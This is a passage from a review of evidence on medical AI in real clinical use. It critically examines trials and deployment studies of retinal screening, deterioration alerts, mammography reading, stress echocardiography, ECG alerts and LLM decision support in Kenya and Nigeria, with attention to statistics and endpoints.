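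Even fewer studies measure what staff do with the output. Xu, Veillard and Kong (2026), in *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, charted 275 papers and found workflow or process measures in 13. Their screening favoured papers that mentioned prospective evaluation, implementation or costs, so the share across all medical AI research is probably lower.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

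Google's eye-screening system is the best-known case of a model that graded images well but had problems in the clinic. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes that can lead to blindness. In 2019 Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues tested it on 25,326 stored photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. For disease serious enough to refer, it had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 96%, compared with 74% and 98% for the programme's human graders. All the photographs in that test were clear enough to grade.

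In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Emma Beede and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that were using the system. Retinal photographs come out best in a dark room, but only two of the clinics had a dedicated screening room that staff could darken. In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 images (21%) as too poor to grade. Rejecting poor images is a sensible safety rule, but nurses were frustrated when the system rejected images they thought they could read themselves.

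Under the original study rules, a patient whose image was rejected had to see a specialist at another hospital, which could mean a long journey and a day off work for someone with healthy eyes. Some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study for this reason. Slow internet connections also delayed screening, since each image had to reach a remote server. At one clinic the connection failed for two hours, and staff screened about 100 patients that day instead of the usual 200. The researchers later changed the rules so that an eye specialist reviewed the unreadable images before anyone had to travel.

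The 97% figure reflects none of this. An evaluator could have found part of it easily by running the system on every photograph the clinics had taken, including the bad ones. The travel and the nurses' reactions would have been much harder to find without visiting the clinics.

The later accuracy study, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues' *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (2022), was more favourable. It analysed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary-care sites between December 2018 and March 2020, overlapping with Beede's fieldwork. For sight-threatening disease, the system had a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 95%. Retina specialists who read the same patients' photographs had a similar specificity but a sensitivity of 85%. The system's 91% sensitivity is not directly comparable with the 97% from the earlier test, which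 included milder disease.

The two live studies are reasonably consistent. The system graded photographs about as well as specialists did, but the clinics had trouble taking usable photographs and getting patients to follow-up care. Nearly a third of the patients in the accuracy study were referred, some because their images were unreadable. That study had no comparison group of clinics working without the system, so it can't show whether the screening saved anyone's sight.

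### Deterioration alerts and deaths

Some hospitals have also counted deaths. In 2026, Thomas Nahass, Joseph Hanna and colleagues published a study in *NEJM AI* of the Epic Deterioration Index at RWJBarnabas Health, a group of hospitals in New Jersey. The index scores how likely a patient is to get suddenly worse, from 0 to 100. Among 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals, deaths fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the hospitals introduced the system, according to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*.

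Becker's Hospital Review describes a validation phase in which a committee checked how often the alerts fired and for whom, then adjusted them because they were too sensitive. The group also decided to alert the rapid response team, critical-care staff who treat deteriorating patients on ordinary wards, instead of the patient's own doctor or nurse. The program sends no message for patients already in intensive or comfort care, or within six hours of another such alert (Pennic, 2026, *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*). After the change, rapid response teams saw 37.5% of high-risk patients, up from 25.3%, and transfers to intensive care didn't rise significantly.

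Pennic's headline figure of 18% is a reduction in the *odds* of death after adjusting for differences between patients, so calling it an 18% cut in deaths is slightly wrong. Applied to the original death rate of 23.1%, it would lower the rate to about 19.8%, a fall of 3.3 percentage points rather than the 4.5 observed. The unadjusted figures imply a 24% reduction in the odds, so some of the observed fall probably came from a change in who the patients were.

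A fall of 3.3 points would still be a very large benefit, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate the alert's effect from the effects of everything else that changed. AONL's *RWJBarnabus reduces patient mortality by 20%* reported in 2024 that the same hospitals had also introduced a sepsis alert and a new process for reviewing deaths. They were also finishing a move to Epic's record system around that time. The researchers credit a package that included staff education and greater awareness, and one senior author said the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm".

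Measuring deaths among high-risk patients has a subtler problem, because the score itself determines who belongs to that group. Suppose 1,000 patients cross the threshold before the change and 231 die. Afterwards, newly trained nurses record vital signs more often, and brief abnormalities push another 242 patients over the threshold, all of whom would have survived anyway. Now 231 of 1,242 die, so the death rate has fallen from 23.1% to 18.6%, the full 4.5 points, without any lives being saved. This example is invented and extreme, and risk adjustment should remove some of such an effect, but deaths among *all* inpatients would be a safer measure. Deaths within 30 days would be better still, because deaths in hospital can also fall when more dying patients go home or to a hospice.

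*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) evaluated the same index at another hospital with a stronger design, a natural experiment at the alert threshold. It covered 9,938 patients on four general medical units. Patients on both sides of the threshold were in hospital during the same period, so a new sepsis programme or a milder winter would affect both groups. For patients near the threshold, the alert lowered the risk of a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points. The estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1 points) because only 963 patients were close enough to the threshold for the main analysis.

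At RWJBarnabas, more rapid response visits were a sign that the alert was working, while in the threshold study fewer visits counted as a success. Both can make sense, because the alert in the threshold study brought together the ward's own nurse and doctor, who might then not need to call the team. But this means the combined outcome could improve without any patient being healthier, so a fall in deaths or cardiac arrests alone would be more convincing.

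The index is not an especially good predictor. In a 2024 comparison on stored records, its AUROC was 0.808, below the 0.831 of the National Early Warning Score, a points system that uses no AI. Better predictions might not add much on most wards. *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a retrospective study in *The Lancet Digital Health* of 2.08 million Danish hospital encounters. A machine-learning model correctly identified at most 1.9 more deaths per 10,000 patients than the National Early Warning Score did, but the gain was 78 per 10,000 among patients whose scores were already high.

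If the New Jersey result is even partly right, a fairly ordinary score did a lot of good once it reached people who could act on it. RWJBarnabas could test this with data it already has by checking whether deaths drop at a score of 60, its alert threshold.

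## Randomised trials of image readers and alerts in hospitals

A randomised trial avoids the main weakness of RWJBarnabas's before-and-after comparison because it compares both kinds of care over the same period. Breast screening is a useful first example because radiologists there have adopted reading software twice, with very different results.

### Breast screening

Radiologists began using computer-aided detection (CAD) in the late 1990s. The software marked suspicious spots on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and the radiologist decided whether to call the woman back. CAD had looked good in reader studies, where radiologists read a fixed set of stored images with and without it. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Joshua Fenton and colleagues, 2007) examined 43 American screening centres, seven of which introduced CAD. At those seven centres,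 specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and the biopsy rate rose by about a fifth. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, a difference that chance could explain. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Constance Lehman and colleagues, 2015) compared about 500,000 mammograms read with CAD and 130,000 read without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms in both groups.

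Neither study was randomised, but the rarity of cancer in screening is a likely reason why results in practice fell short of those in the reader studies. Only about 5 in 1,000 women at a screening centre have cancer, far fewer than in a typical reader study, so nearly every mark is a false alarm. Radiologists probably learn to dismiss the marks, including some that point to real cancers.

The Swedish MASAI trial tested newer software in a different role. Between April 2021 and December 2022, its investigators randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across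 different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*.

This cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The largest possible cut was 50%, because every mammogram still had at least one reader. Roughly one mammogram in eight must therefore have had two readers.

In the trial's interim safety analysis of 80,033 women, radiologists had found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). With all participants included, the rates were 6.4 and 5.0, a 29% increase. The final results cover the main outcome, interval cancers, which screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening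 with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the rates. The counts are in the journal's press release, reproduced in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
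| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Total cancers | 420 | 355 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that a new method is not worse than the standard one by more than a margin fixed in advance, rather than that it is better. The margin was 20%, so the investigators had to rule out an interval-cancer rate more than 1.20 times the standard one. The observed ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the AI met the criterion for non-inferiority.

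The same confidence interval includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The press release nevertheless reports a 12% reduction and states that AI led to fewer aggressive or advanced cancers. There were 43 interval cancers of the more aggressive subtypes in the AI group and 59 in the control group. This was the largest relative difference of this kind, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that big about one time in nine. Gommers and colleagues rightly present these counts as descriptive.

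The improvement in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Randomisation should have put about the same number of cancers in each group, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more in the AI group. Most of these were probably slow-growing cancers that would otherwise have surfaced more than two years later, or never. Finding them raises the measured sensitivity even if radiologists miss just as many fast-growing ones. If radiologists had found 65 more cancers at screening in the standard group, and it still had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 77.9%. That increase accounts for about 60% of the improvement. The rest comes from the AI group having 11 fewer interval cancers, which could easily be due to chance.

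Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* interprets this as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. This is plausible, but a harmless invasive cancer could have the same features. The next screening round should help to settle the question. If the AI mostly led to earlier diagnoses, radiologists should then find fewer cancers in the AI group than in the control group.

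The results are also loosely consistent with what researchers had predicted from old images. The press release cites estimates that 20–30% of interval cancers were visible on the previous mammogram. On stored Norwegian mammograms, the software version used in MASAI gave its top score to 45% of the cancers that later surfaced between screening rounds. Neither figure forecasts how many interval cancers the AI would prevent, because a top score in MASAI only led to a second reading, which every woman in the standard group had anyway, and a radiologist still had to accept the software's mark. The trial's confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, which is too wide to show whether the lower estimate was right.

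The best-supported finding is that radiologists using the software could do a little over half the usual reading without missing appreciably more cancers. CAD had not saved work in this way, because it gave a single American reader extra marks to check, whereas the Swedish software replaced most second readings. The result may not hold everywhere, since MASAI used one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one country, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced.

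### PROTEUS

The British PROTEUS trial also had a non-inferiority design, but it failed to show non-inferiority. It tested the use of AI in stress echocardiography, an ultrasound scan that shows how the heart moves before and after exercise or a drug makes it work harder. Muscle that moves poorly under stress suggests a blocked artery, and the cardiologist may then refer the patient for an angiogram, an invasive X-ray of the arteries. EchoGo Pro, a program from the Oxford company Ultromics, analyses the same scan and rates the risk of severe disease as high or low.

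The earlier evidence was strong. *Machine learning in cardiac stress test interpretation* reports that the model had a sensitivity of 84.4% and a specificity of 92.7% in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on part of a dataset and tests it on the rest. *Artificial Intelligence in Echocardiography* reports that the model raised clinicians' sensitivity by 10% and brought their AUROC to 0.93 in a reader study. According to the trial's registry entry, reproduced by Veeva, the expected benefit was significant, with more accurate readings, less variation between readers and lower costs. Woodward, Bajre and colleagues (2023) set out the trial's plan in *PROTEUS Study*. For the main calculation, they assumed that clinicians would reach an AUROC of 0.95 both with and without the AI, and they set the margin at 0.05.

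*Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection* reports a trial that randomised 2,341 patients at 20 hospitals and followed 2,213 of them for six months. The outcome was whether the clinician made the right decision about an angiogram. The AUROC was 0.63 with AI and 0.55 without, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.22 to 0.39. To pass, the trial needed the lower end of that interval to be above −0.05, so it failed even though the AI group did slightly better. It could not rule out that AI made decisions considerably worse or considerably better.

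The underlying counts are tiny. Clinical Trials Arena reports the referrals, and the last row below follows from the trial's sensitivity figures.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Referred for an angiogram | 49 | 36 |
| Referred and had severe disease | 34 | 27 |
| Not referred, then had an acute coronary event or died | 19 | 22 |

Clinicians with the AI referred 13 more patients, seven of them correctly. Woodward and colleagues had expected about one in 13 patients to have severe disease, which would have meant 170 of those followed up. The trial found 102, counting both the correct referrals and the missed cases.

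The AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.63 are not directly comparable. For a yes-or-no decision, the AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Those were 64.2% and 98.6% with AI, and 55.1% and 99.2% without, which would give AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.77. The published values are much lower, presumably because the trial's statistical model calculated them differently. Sensitivity was still well below what the earlier studies had suggested, but PROTEUS counted heart attacks and deaths over the following six months as misses, which is a harder test than spotting disease on a scan.

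A later analysis of 854 patients from the AI group, *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* (Mahdavi, White and colleagues, 2026), helps to explain why the AI changed so little. Clinicians found only 10 of the scans inconclusive, but the program rejected 222 (26%) for poor image quality, so those patients got no usable help from it. Google's eye-screening system had a similar problem in Thailand.

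Mahdavi and colleagues report 60% agreement between program and clinician, but they include the rejected scans in the total. Where both produced a result, they agreed on 512 of 625 patients, or 82%, mostly because both judged the patient healthy. They agreed much less about disease. Of the 115 readable scans that clinicians called positive, the program rated only 38 as high risk. Part of this disagreement arose because clinicians were looking for poorly moving muscle, while the program was estimating whether an artery was at least 70% blocked. The program also flagged 36 patients, about 4% of the group, whom clinicians had judged negative. These patients were its main opportunity to find disease that clinicians had missed.

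In the trial's subgroup analysis, the AI seemed to help more at hospitals that perform few stress echocardiograms. This is plausible because the test depends heavily on the reader's experience, and Woodward and colleagues cite published accuracies ranging from 60% to 94%. But with 102 cases of disease across 20 hospitals, the subgroup result can only justify another trial, preferably one confined to low-volume hospitals.

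### An alert that reduced deaths

*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports one of the few trials in which an alert lowered the death rate. The AI used only a patient's electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate their risk of dying. It then sent doctors a report and a warning message about patients at high risk. The trial involved 39 doctors and 15,965 hospital patients. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the control group. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of death over time, was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99).

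If that result is right, the system saved about one life for every 140 patients. The reduction in deaths was concentrated among patients with high-risk ECGs (hazard ratio 0.69), as we would expect if the alert caused it. High-risk patients in the alert group also received more intensive care than similar patients in the control group.

There are two reasons to expect a smaller effect elsewhere. First, by the sample-size formula given earlier, a trial needs about 12,200 patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 4.3% to 3.6%, and this one had about 8,000. A trial of that size misses such an effect fairly often, and its significant results tend to overestimate the effect. Second, cardiac deaths among high-risk patients in the trial fell from 2.4% to 0.2%, a reduction of more than nine in ten, which is more than anyone should expect from an alert. The confidence interval for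 that hazard ratio runs from 0.01 to 0.56, about as wide as it would be if only one patient in the alert group had died of a cardiac cause.

The investigators don't fully know how the alert saved lives. An ECG warning doesn't specify a treatment, so doctors may have examined the patient again, ordered tests or moved the patient to a unit with closer monitoring. A hospital that installs the same software but has no spare intensive-care beds may not get the same result.

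### Accurate tools that changed little

A Dutch trial called MARS-ED also gave doctors an estimate of patients' risk of death, with almost no effect. The score, RISKINDEX, uses age, sex and routine blood tests to predict whether an emergency patient will die within 31 days. The trial's protocol, *Machine learning for risk stratification in the emergency department (MARS-ED)*, says the score had been very accurate at three other hospitals, with AUROCs from 0.88 to 0.98. ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.84 in the trial. That is a modest drop, and still better than the doctors' intuition, which scored 0.73 to 0.76 depending on the question they answered.

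The investigators randomised 1,303 patients and showed doctors the score for 644 of them. Seeing the score changed the treatment plan for one patient, and 45 patients died in each group. The score was higher than the doctors expected in about 27% of cases, or some 170 patients, so it did give them new information. But they saw it only after examining the patient and making a preliminary plan, and a risk of death doesn't indicate what to do differently. In the ECG trial, by contrast, a warning identified the high-risk patients. Comparing two trials can't prove that this explains their different results, but it would be cheap to test by randomising when and how doctors receive the same score.

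In other trials, staff hardly used the tool. In *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) randomised 205 British general practices and gave doctors at 96 of them a stethoscope that records heart sounds and a short ECG and uses AI to check for heart failure, an irregular heartbeat and valve disease. After 12 months, the rate of new heart-failure diagnoses at these practices was 0.94 times the rate at the others (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02), so the device had not increased detection.

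Those practices had 701,933 registered patients, and doctors recorded 12,725 examinations with the device, or about one a month for each of the 972 users. Imperial College London's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* reports 1,342 new heart-failure cases at these practices. Even with a much better algorithm, raising that number by 10% would have required about one extra diagnosis for every 95 examinations.

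Health Tech World's *AI stethoscope detects serious heart conditions faster in primary care, study finds* (2026) emphasises that the device found more disease when doctors used it as intended. Kelshiker and colleagues do report an association between use and detection, but the trial randomised practices, and doctors then chose which patients to examine with the stethoscope. Doctors are more likely to use it on a breathless patient with swollen ankles, who is already more likely to have heart failure. Statistical adjustment can remove some of this bias, but it can't account for anything the doctor noticed and didn't record.

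Doctors' use of a tool can also fall sharply after a good start. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) describes a four-week, non-randomised pilot of SHAKED, an advice tool for emergency doctors. One emergency unit had the tool, and a parallel unit worked without it. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, gives the main results for the pilot's 1,138 patients. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but doctors' use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% of opportunities, and patients stayed 4.9 hours in both units.

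Yesil attributes the decline in use to tiredness. Each extra hour on shift cut a doctor's odds of opening the tool by 28%. At that rate, a 70% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would fall to about 14% after eight hours. But fatigue within a shift doesn't explain why use declined from week to week, because doctors presumably started the fourth week's shifts as fresh as the first week's. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have learned which cases the tool helped with. Their odds of using it were about three times as high for radiology consultations. A one-week pilot would have missed most of the decline.

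### How representative are these trials?

In *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, Ryan Han and colleagues (2024) reviewed 86 trials. Seventy (81%) had a favourable result on their primary endpoint, and 54 (63%) took place at a single centre. Such trials are rare. A 2026 review of 4,667 medical AI studies classed only about 112 (2.4%) as randomised. Abulibdeh and colleagues could link only 34 of 1,357 FDA-authorised devices to a registered trial, and only three to a trial that focused on patient outcomes.

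These small numbers don't show that medical AI usually disappoints in use or that companies avoid finding out. Shroff (2026) notes in *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* that FDA authorisation and clinical validation establish different things, so a missing trial does not mean that the device failed one. The 2.4% is low partly because a single system can generate many retrospective papers before anyone starts a trial. Most of the trials that Han and colleagues found were successful.

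Favourable results were too common among the published trials, at 81%. Investigators often plan for 80% power, so even if every AI system worked exactly as well as they hoped, only about 80% of trials would succeed. Suppose that 60% of systems work and that 2.5% of trials of useless systems succeed by chance. Then 49% of all trials would be favourable (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.025). If researchers published every favourable trial, they would have to publish fewer than a quarter of the unfavourable ones for the published share to reach 81%.

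Publication bias on that scale is possible, and Han and colleagues warn that some is likely. But the success rate can also be high because hospitals drop weak systems before a trial, as they should. The ultrasound model that failed its silent trial, for example, would not have reached a randomised trial without improvement. The 81% therefore applies to systems that had already passed earlier tests, and is little guide to how an average product would perform.

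The choice of endpoint also affects how easily a trial succeeds. Gastroenterology supplied more of the 86 trials than any other specialty. In a typical one, software highlights possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, and the investigators count how many growths the doctor finds. Finding growths is close to the task the software was built for, so success is much easier than if they counted cancer deaths. Yadav and Gupta (2026), in *Machine learning and AI for cancer research and care*, grade seven representative studies of cancer AI by how far each had moved towards clinical testing. The only one in the top category is a randomised colonoscopy trial, and they list its surrogate endpoint as its main limitation. Non-inferiority trials also make success easier, because a system that changes nothing can pass if the trial is large enough.

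A different concern with single-centre trials is that the hospital is often where the developers work, and its staff may have helped design the tool. They are likely to use it more faithfully than doctors at 96 general practices who are sent a new stethoscope. Small local trials are also the easiest to abandon without reporting it.

Unfavourable results from large trials do get published. TRICORDER appeared in *The Lancet*, and PROTEUS appeared in *NEJM AI* even though Paul Leeson and Ross Upton, who helped to lead it, had co-founded the company that sells the software. Publication bias therefore isn't total, but we can't tell from these examples how strong it is.

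Trial registries could help show whether missing results inflate the 81% success rate. Someone could list every medical AI trial registered before, say, 2023, check which ones have reported results, and ask the investigators who ran the others what they found. If most of the unpublished trials failed, counting them would lower the rate.

A trial can succeed and still show a much smaller benefit than its developers predicted, so even a corrected success rate wouldn't show whether deployment usually falls short of expectations. Trial protocols contain better evidence, because investigators have to state the effect they expect in order to calculate a sample size, before they see any results. Comparing those expected effects with the trials' results, where both use the same measure, would show how often deployment falls short and by how much.

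## Trials of language models that advise clinicians and patients

Most of the tools in these trials produce a score, a warning or a mark on an image. A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, gives advice in ordinary sentences and can comment on almost any illness. That makes it attractive to clinics with few doctors, but also makes success harder to define. Unlike an alert for kidney failure, advice about a feverish child can't be judged only as right or wrong, because it can be correct and safe and still tell the clinician nothing new.

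Researchers often ask experts to grade a language model's advice, or the notes that clinicians write after reading it. Studies in Kenya and Nigeria collected these grades and also examined other evidence, including patients' recoveries and laboratory tests.

### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a supervised internship. AI Consult, a program inside Penda's electronic record, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officers' notes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works.

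When an officer fills in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines, and clicks elsewhere, the program sends the model everything written so far. It adds Penda's instructions, a summary of clinical guidelines and some worked examples. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, but the officer still makes every decision. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the officer has to acknowledge before continuing.

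Penda needed several attempts to get the timing right, and it ran into problems that a benchmark of medical questions would not have exposed. In the first version, officers had to click a button to get advice, and used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda then ran the check when the officer sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take it back. In another test, acknowledging one red alert could set off a new check, which trapped officers in a series of pop-ups.

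Korom and colleagues (2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult, which Penda had given to half of its staff. Independent physicians read the notes and marked errors. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. It prevented a diagnostic error in about one visit in 18 and a treatment error in about one in 14. These figures imply that clinicians without it made diagnostic errors in roughly 35% of visits and treatment errors in roughly 55%.

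The reviewing physicians could judge only what the clinicians had written down, and AI Consult flags information missing from the notes. A clinician might always ask how long a child has had a fever but rarely record the answer. If the tool prompts the clinician to record it, the reviewer marks one error fewer, although the child's care hasn't changed. The largest reduction in the study, 32%, was in history-taking errors, where this could most easily happen. The share of visits whose first result was red also fell during the study, from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians were improving, but clinicians may also have learned to write notes that avoided red results.

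Better record-keeping probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, because the reviewers also found fewer inappropriate medicines. But the evidence from patients was much weaker. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of the AI group's patients said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Several of the study's researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

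### The randomised trial

A more independent team then ran a randomised trial at the same clinics. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. They randomised officers instead of patients because officers would still apply what they had learned from the tool when treating patients assigned to care without it.

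Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Neither the assistants nor the patients knew which officers had the tool. A panel of six family physicians decided which patients had suffered a "treatment failure", which included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to a hospital or emergency care, and harms such as a missed diagnosis or death.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group, so the unadjusted odds of failure were about 8% higher with AI. The trial's main result, however, was an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), or 23% lower odds with AI.

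The adjustment accounts for differences between clinics and between officers. This matters because the two groups were spread very unevenly across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while the Pipeline clinic had 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at clinics like Zimmerman, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the AI group will look worse for reasons unrelated to AI. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result.

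| Treatment failures | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 9 of 1,000 (0.9%) | 36 of 3,000 (1.2%) |
| Both clinics | 99 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 76 of 4,000 (1.9%) |

AI can reduce failures by a quarter at each clinic and still have a higher combined failure rate, if most of the patients in the AI group attended the clinic with sicker patients. Something like this probably happened in Kenya, since the estimates for individual clinics favoured AI at 14 of the 16. Those estimates are not independent, because the statistical model pulls each one towards the average. Differences between officers could also have contributed, because a busy officer with many failures has a large effect on the raw rate.

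The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, but it isn't very secure. The trial recorded 196 failures among the patients of 103 officers, fewer than two per officer, so the result depends heavily on the statistical model.

The confidence interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase. In absolute terms, Agweyu and colleagues estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. They had planned the trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, which would reduce the odds by about 50%. That is outside the interval, so the tool probably reduced failures by less than they had hoped.

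A smaller benefit could still be worth having. The model cost four cents per patient, so if it prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, each failure prevented would cost about $8 in model fees. Confirming an effect of that size would take roughly 40,000 patients, by the formula given earlier and the trial's own allowance for clustering, or about a year at the trial's rate of enrolment. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, gives a figure of about 139,000 patients. He is probably referring to hospital admissions and deaths, which are much rarer. The paper says that studying those might require more than 100,000 patients.

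### Better notes, similar recoveries

The expert panel also graded the notes from 2,000 visits in the trial. Officers with AI Consult had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for their diagnosis, their treatment plan and the completeness of their notes. This agrees with the 2025 study. Although the notes were clearly better, the trial found no clear change in how patients fared.

These findings are compatible, because most people with a cold recover whatever the officer writes, and better treatment of high blood pressure wouldn't show up within 14 days. Another possible explanation is that notes improved more than care did. The investigators found no clear improvement in any of the actions they checked, which included prescribing antibiotics for fever, testing before giving malaria drugs and referring malnourished children. Officers with the tool newly diagnosed high blood pressure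 in 4.7% of the adults assessed, compared with 5.5% for officers without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

Some of these comparisons were too small to detect much; the one on antibiotics for fever covered 315 patients. An unplanned analysis of all patients was more favourable. Spending on antibiotics was 15 cents per patient lower with AI, a difference almost four times the cost of running the model.

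The officers' responses to red alerts suggest another reason the benefit was small. The panel reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and the responses to them.

| | Number of alerts |
|---|---|
| **Panel's rating of the advice** | |
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 494 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 424 |
| Neutral | 40 |
| Somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 42 |
| **Officer's response** | |
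| Followed the advice fully | 195 |
| Followed it partly | 573 |
| Did not follow it | 232 |

The panel approved of the advice in 918 cases, but officers fully followed it in only 195, so they did not fully follow at least 723 pieces of approved advice. The panel considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases.

On this evidence, getting officers to act on the advice would help more than improving the advice. But the panel, too, worked from records. An officer may know that a patient can't afford a test, or may have already done what the alert suggests without recording it. Advice can also be correct without being useful. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR that the recommendations were helpful about half the time and that the rest were seldom wrong.

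Njeri also described a case that the trial's main outcome would capture poorly. A four-month-old boy came in with what looked like a cold, and a yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate. Njeri listened to his heart, heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri said that without the alert, the boy would have gone home. If his cold had then cleared up within two weeks, the trial could have counted the visit as a success.

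### Three judgements of the same care in Nigeria

Graders who read notes may miss things a doctor in the room would see. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested this at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria.

Each of the 660 patients first saw a community health worker with a three-year diploma, who examined them and wrote a care plan. An LLM commented on the plan, and the health worker could then revise it. An on-site physician then examined the patient again and provided treatment. The health workers' plans were never carried out, so the study measures the quality of advice and decisions rather than effects on health.

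Researchers had two plans for each patient, one from before the LLM's comments and one from after. The on-site physician later graded both without being told which was which. Three academic physicians graded the plans for 59 of the patients, and laboratory tests showed who had malaria, anaemia or a urinary infection.

The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said the LLM had helped them give better care in 95% of visits. But on-site physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the LLM's comments reduced that share by only 0.9 percentage points. The confidence interval runs from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 2, so a large improvement is unlikely. Slightly fewer plans lacked a needed medicine or care instruction, but useless tests rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients.

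The academics were much more positive. The table compares their ratings with the on-site physicians' ratings of the same 59 patients. The researchers picked these patients because the on-site physician had rated the original plan as very harmful or saw a big difference between the plans, so the error rates are not typical.

| | Academics reading the notes | On-site physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Original plans with any error | 63% | 93% |
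| Change after LLM comments | −15.8 points | −3.6 points |
| Original plans risking long-term harm | 20% | 47% |
| Change after LLM comments | −8.4 points | −6.5 points |
| Revised plan judged less harmful | 38% | 34% |
| Original plan judged less harmful | 13% | 41% |

With only 59 patients, some of this disagreement could be chance. If the two sets of ratings are treated as independent, a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference in the "any error" result just includes zero. The two groups also largely agreed about long-term harm. They disagreed most clearly in the last two rows, where academics preferred the revised plan about three times as often as the original, while the on-site physicians slightly preferred the original.

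What the on-site physicians learned from meeting the patients can explain at most part of the difference, because the academics also had the on-site physician's notes and all the test results. They lacked only what the physician had noticed but not written down.

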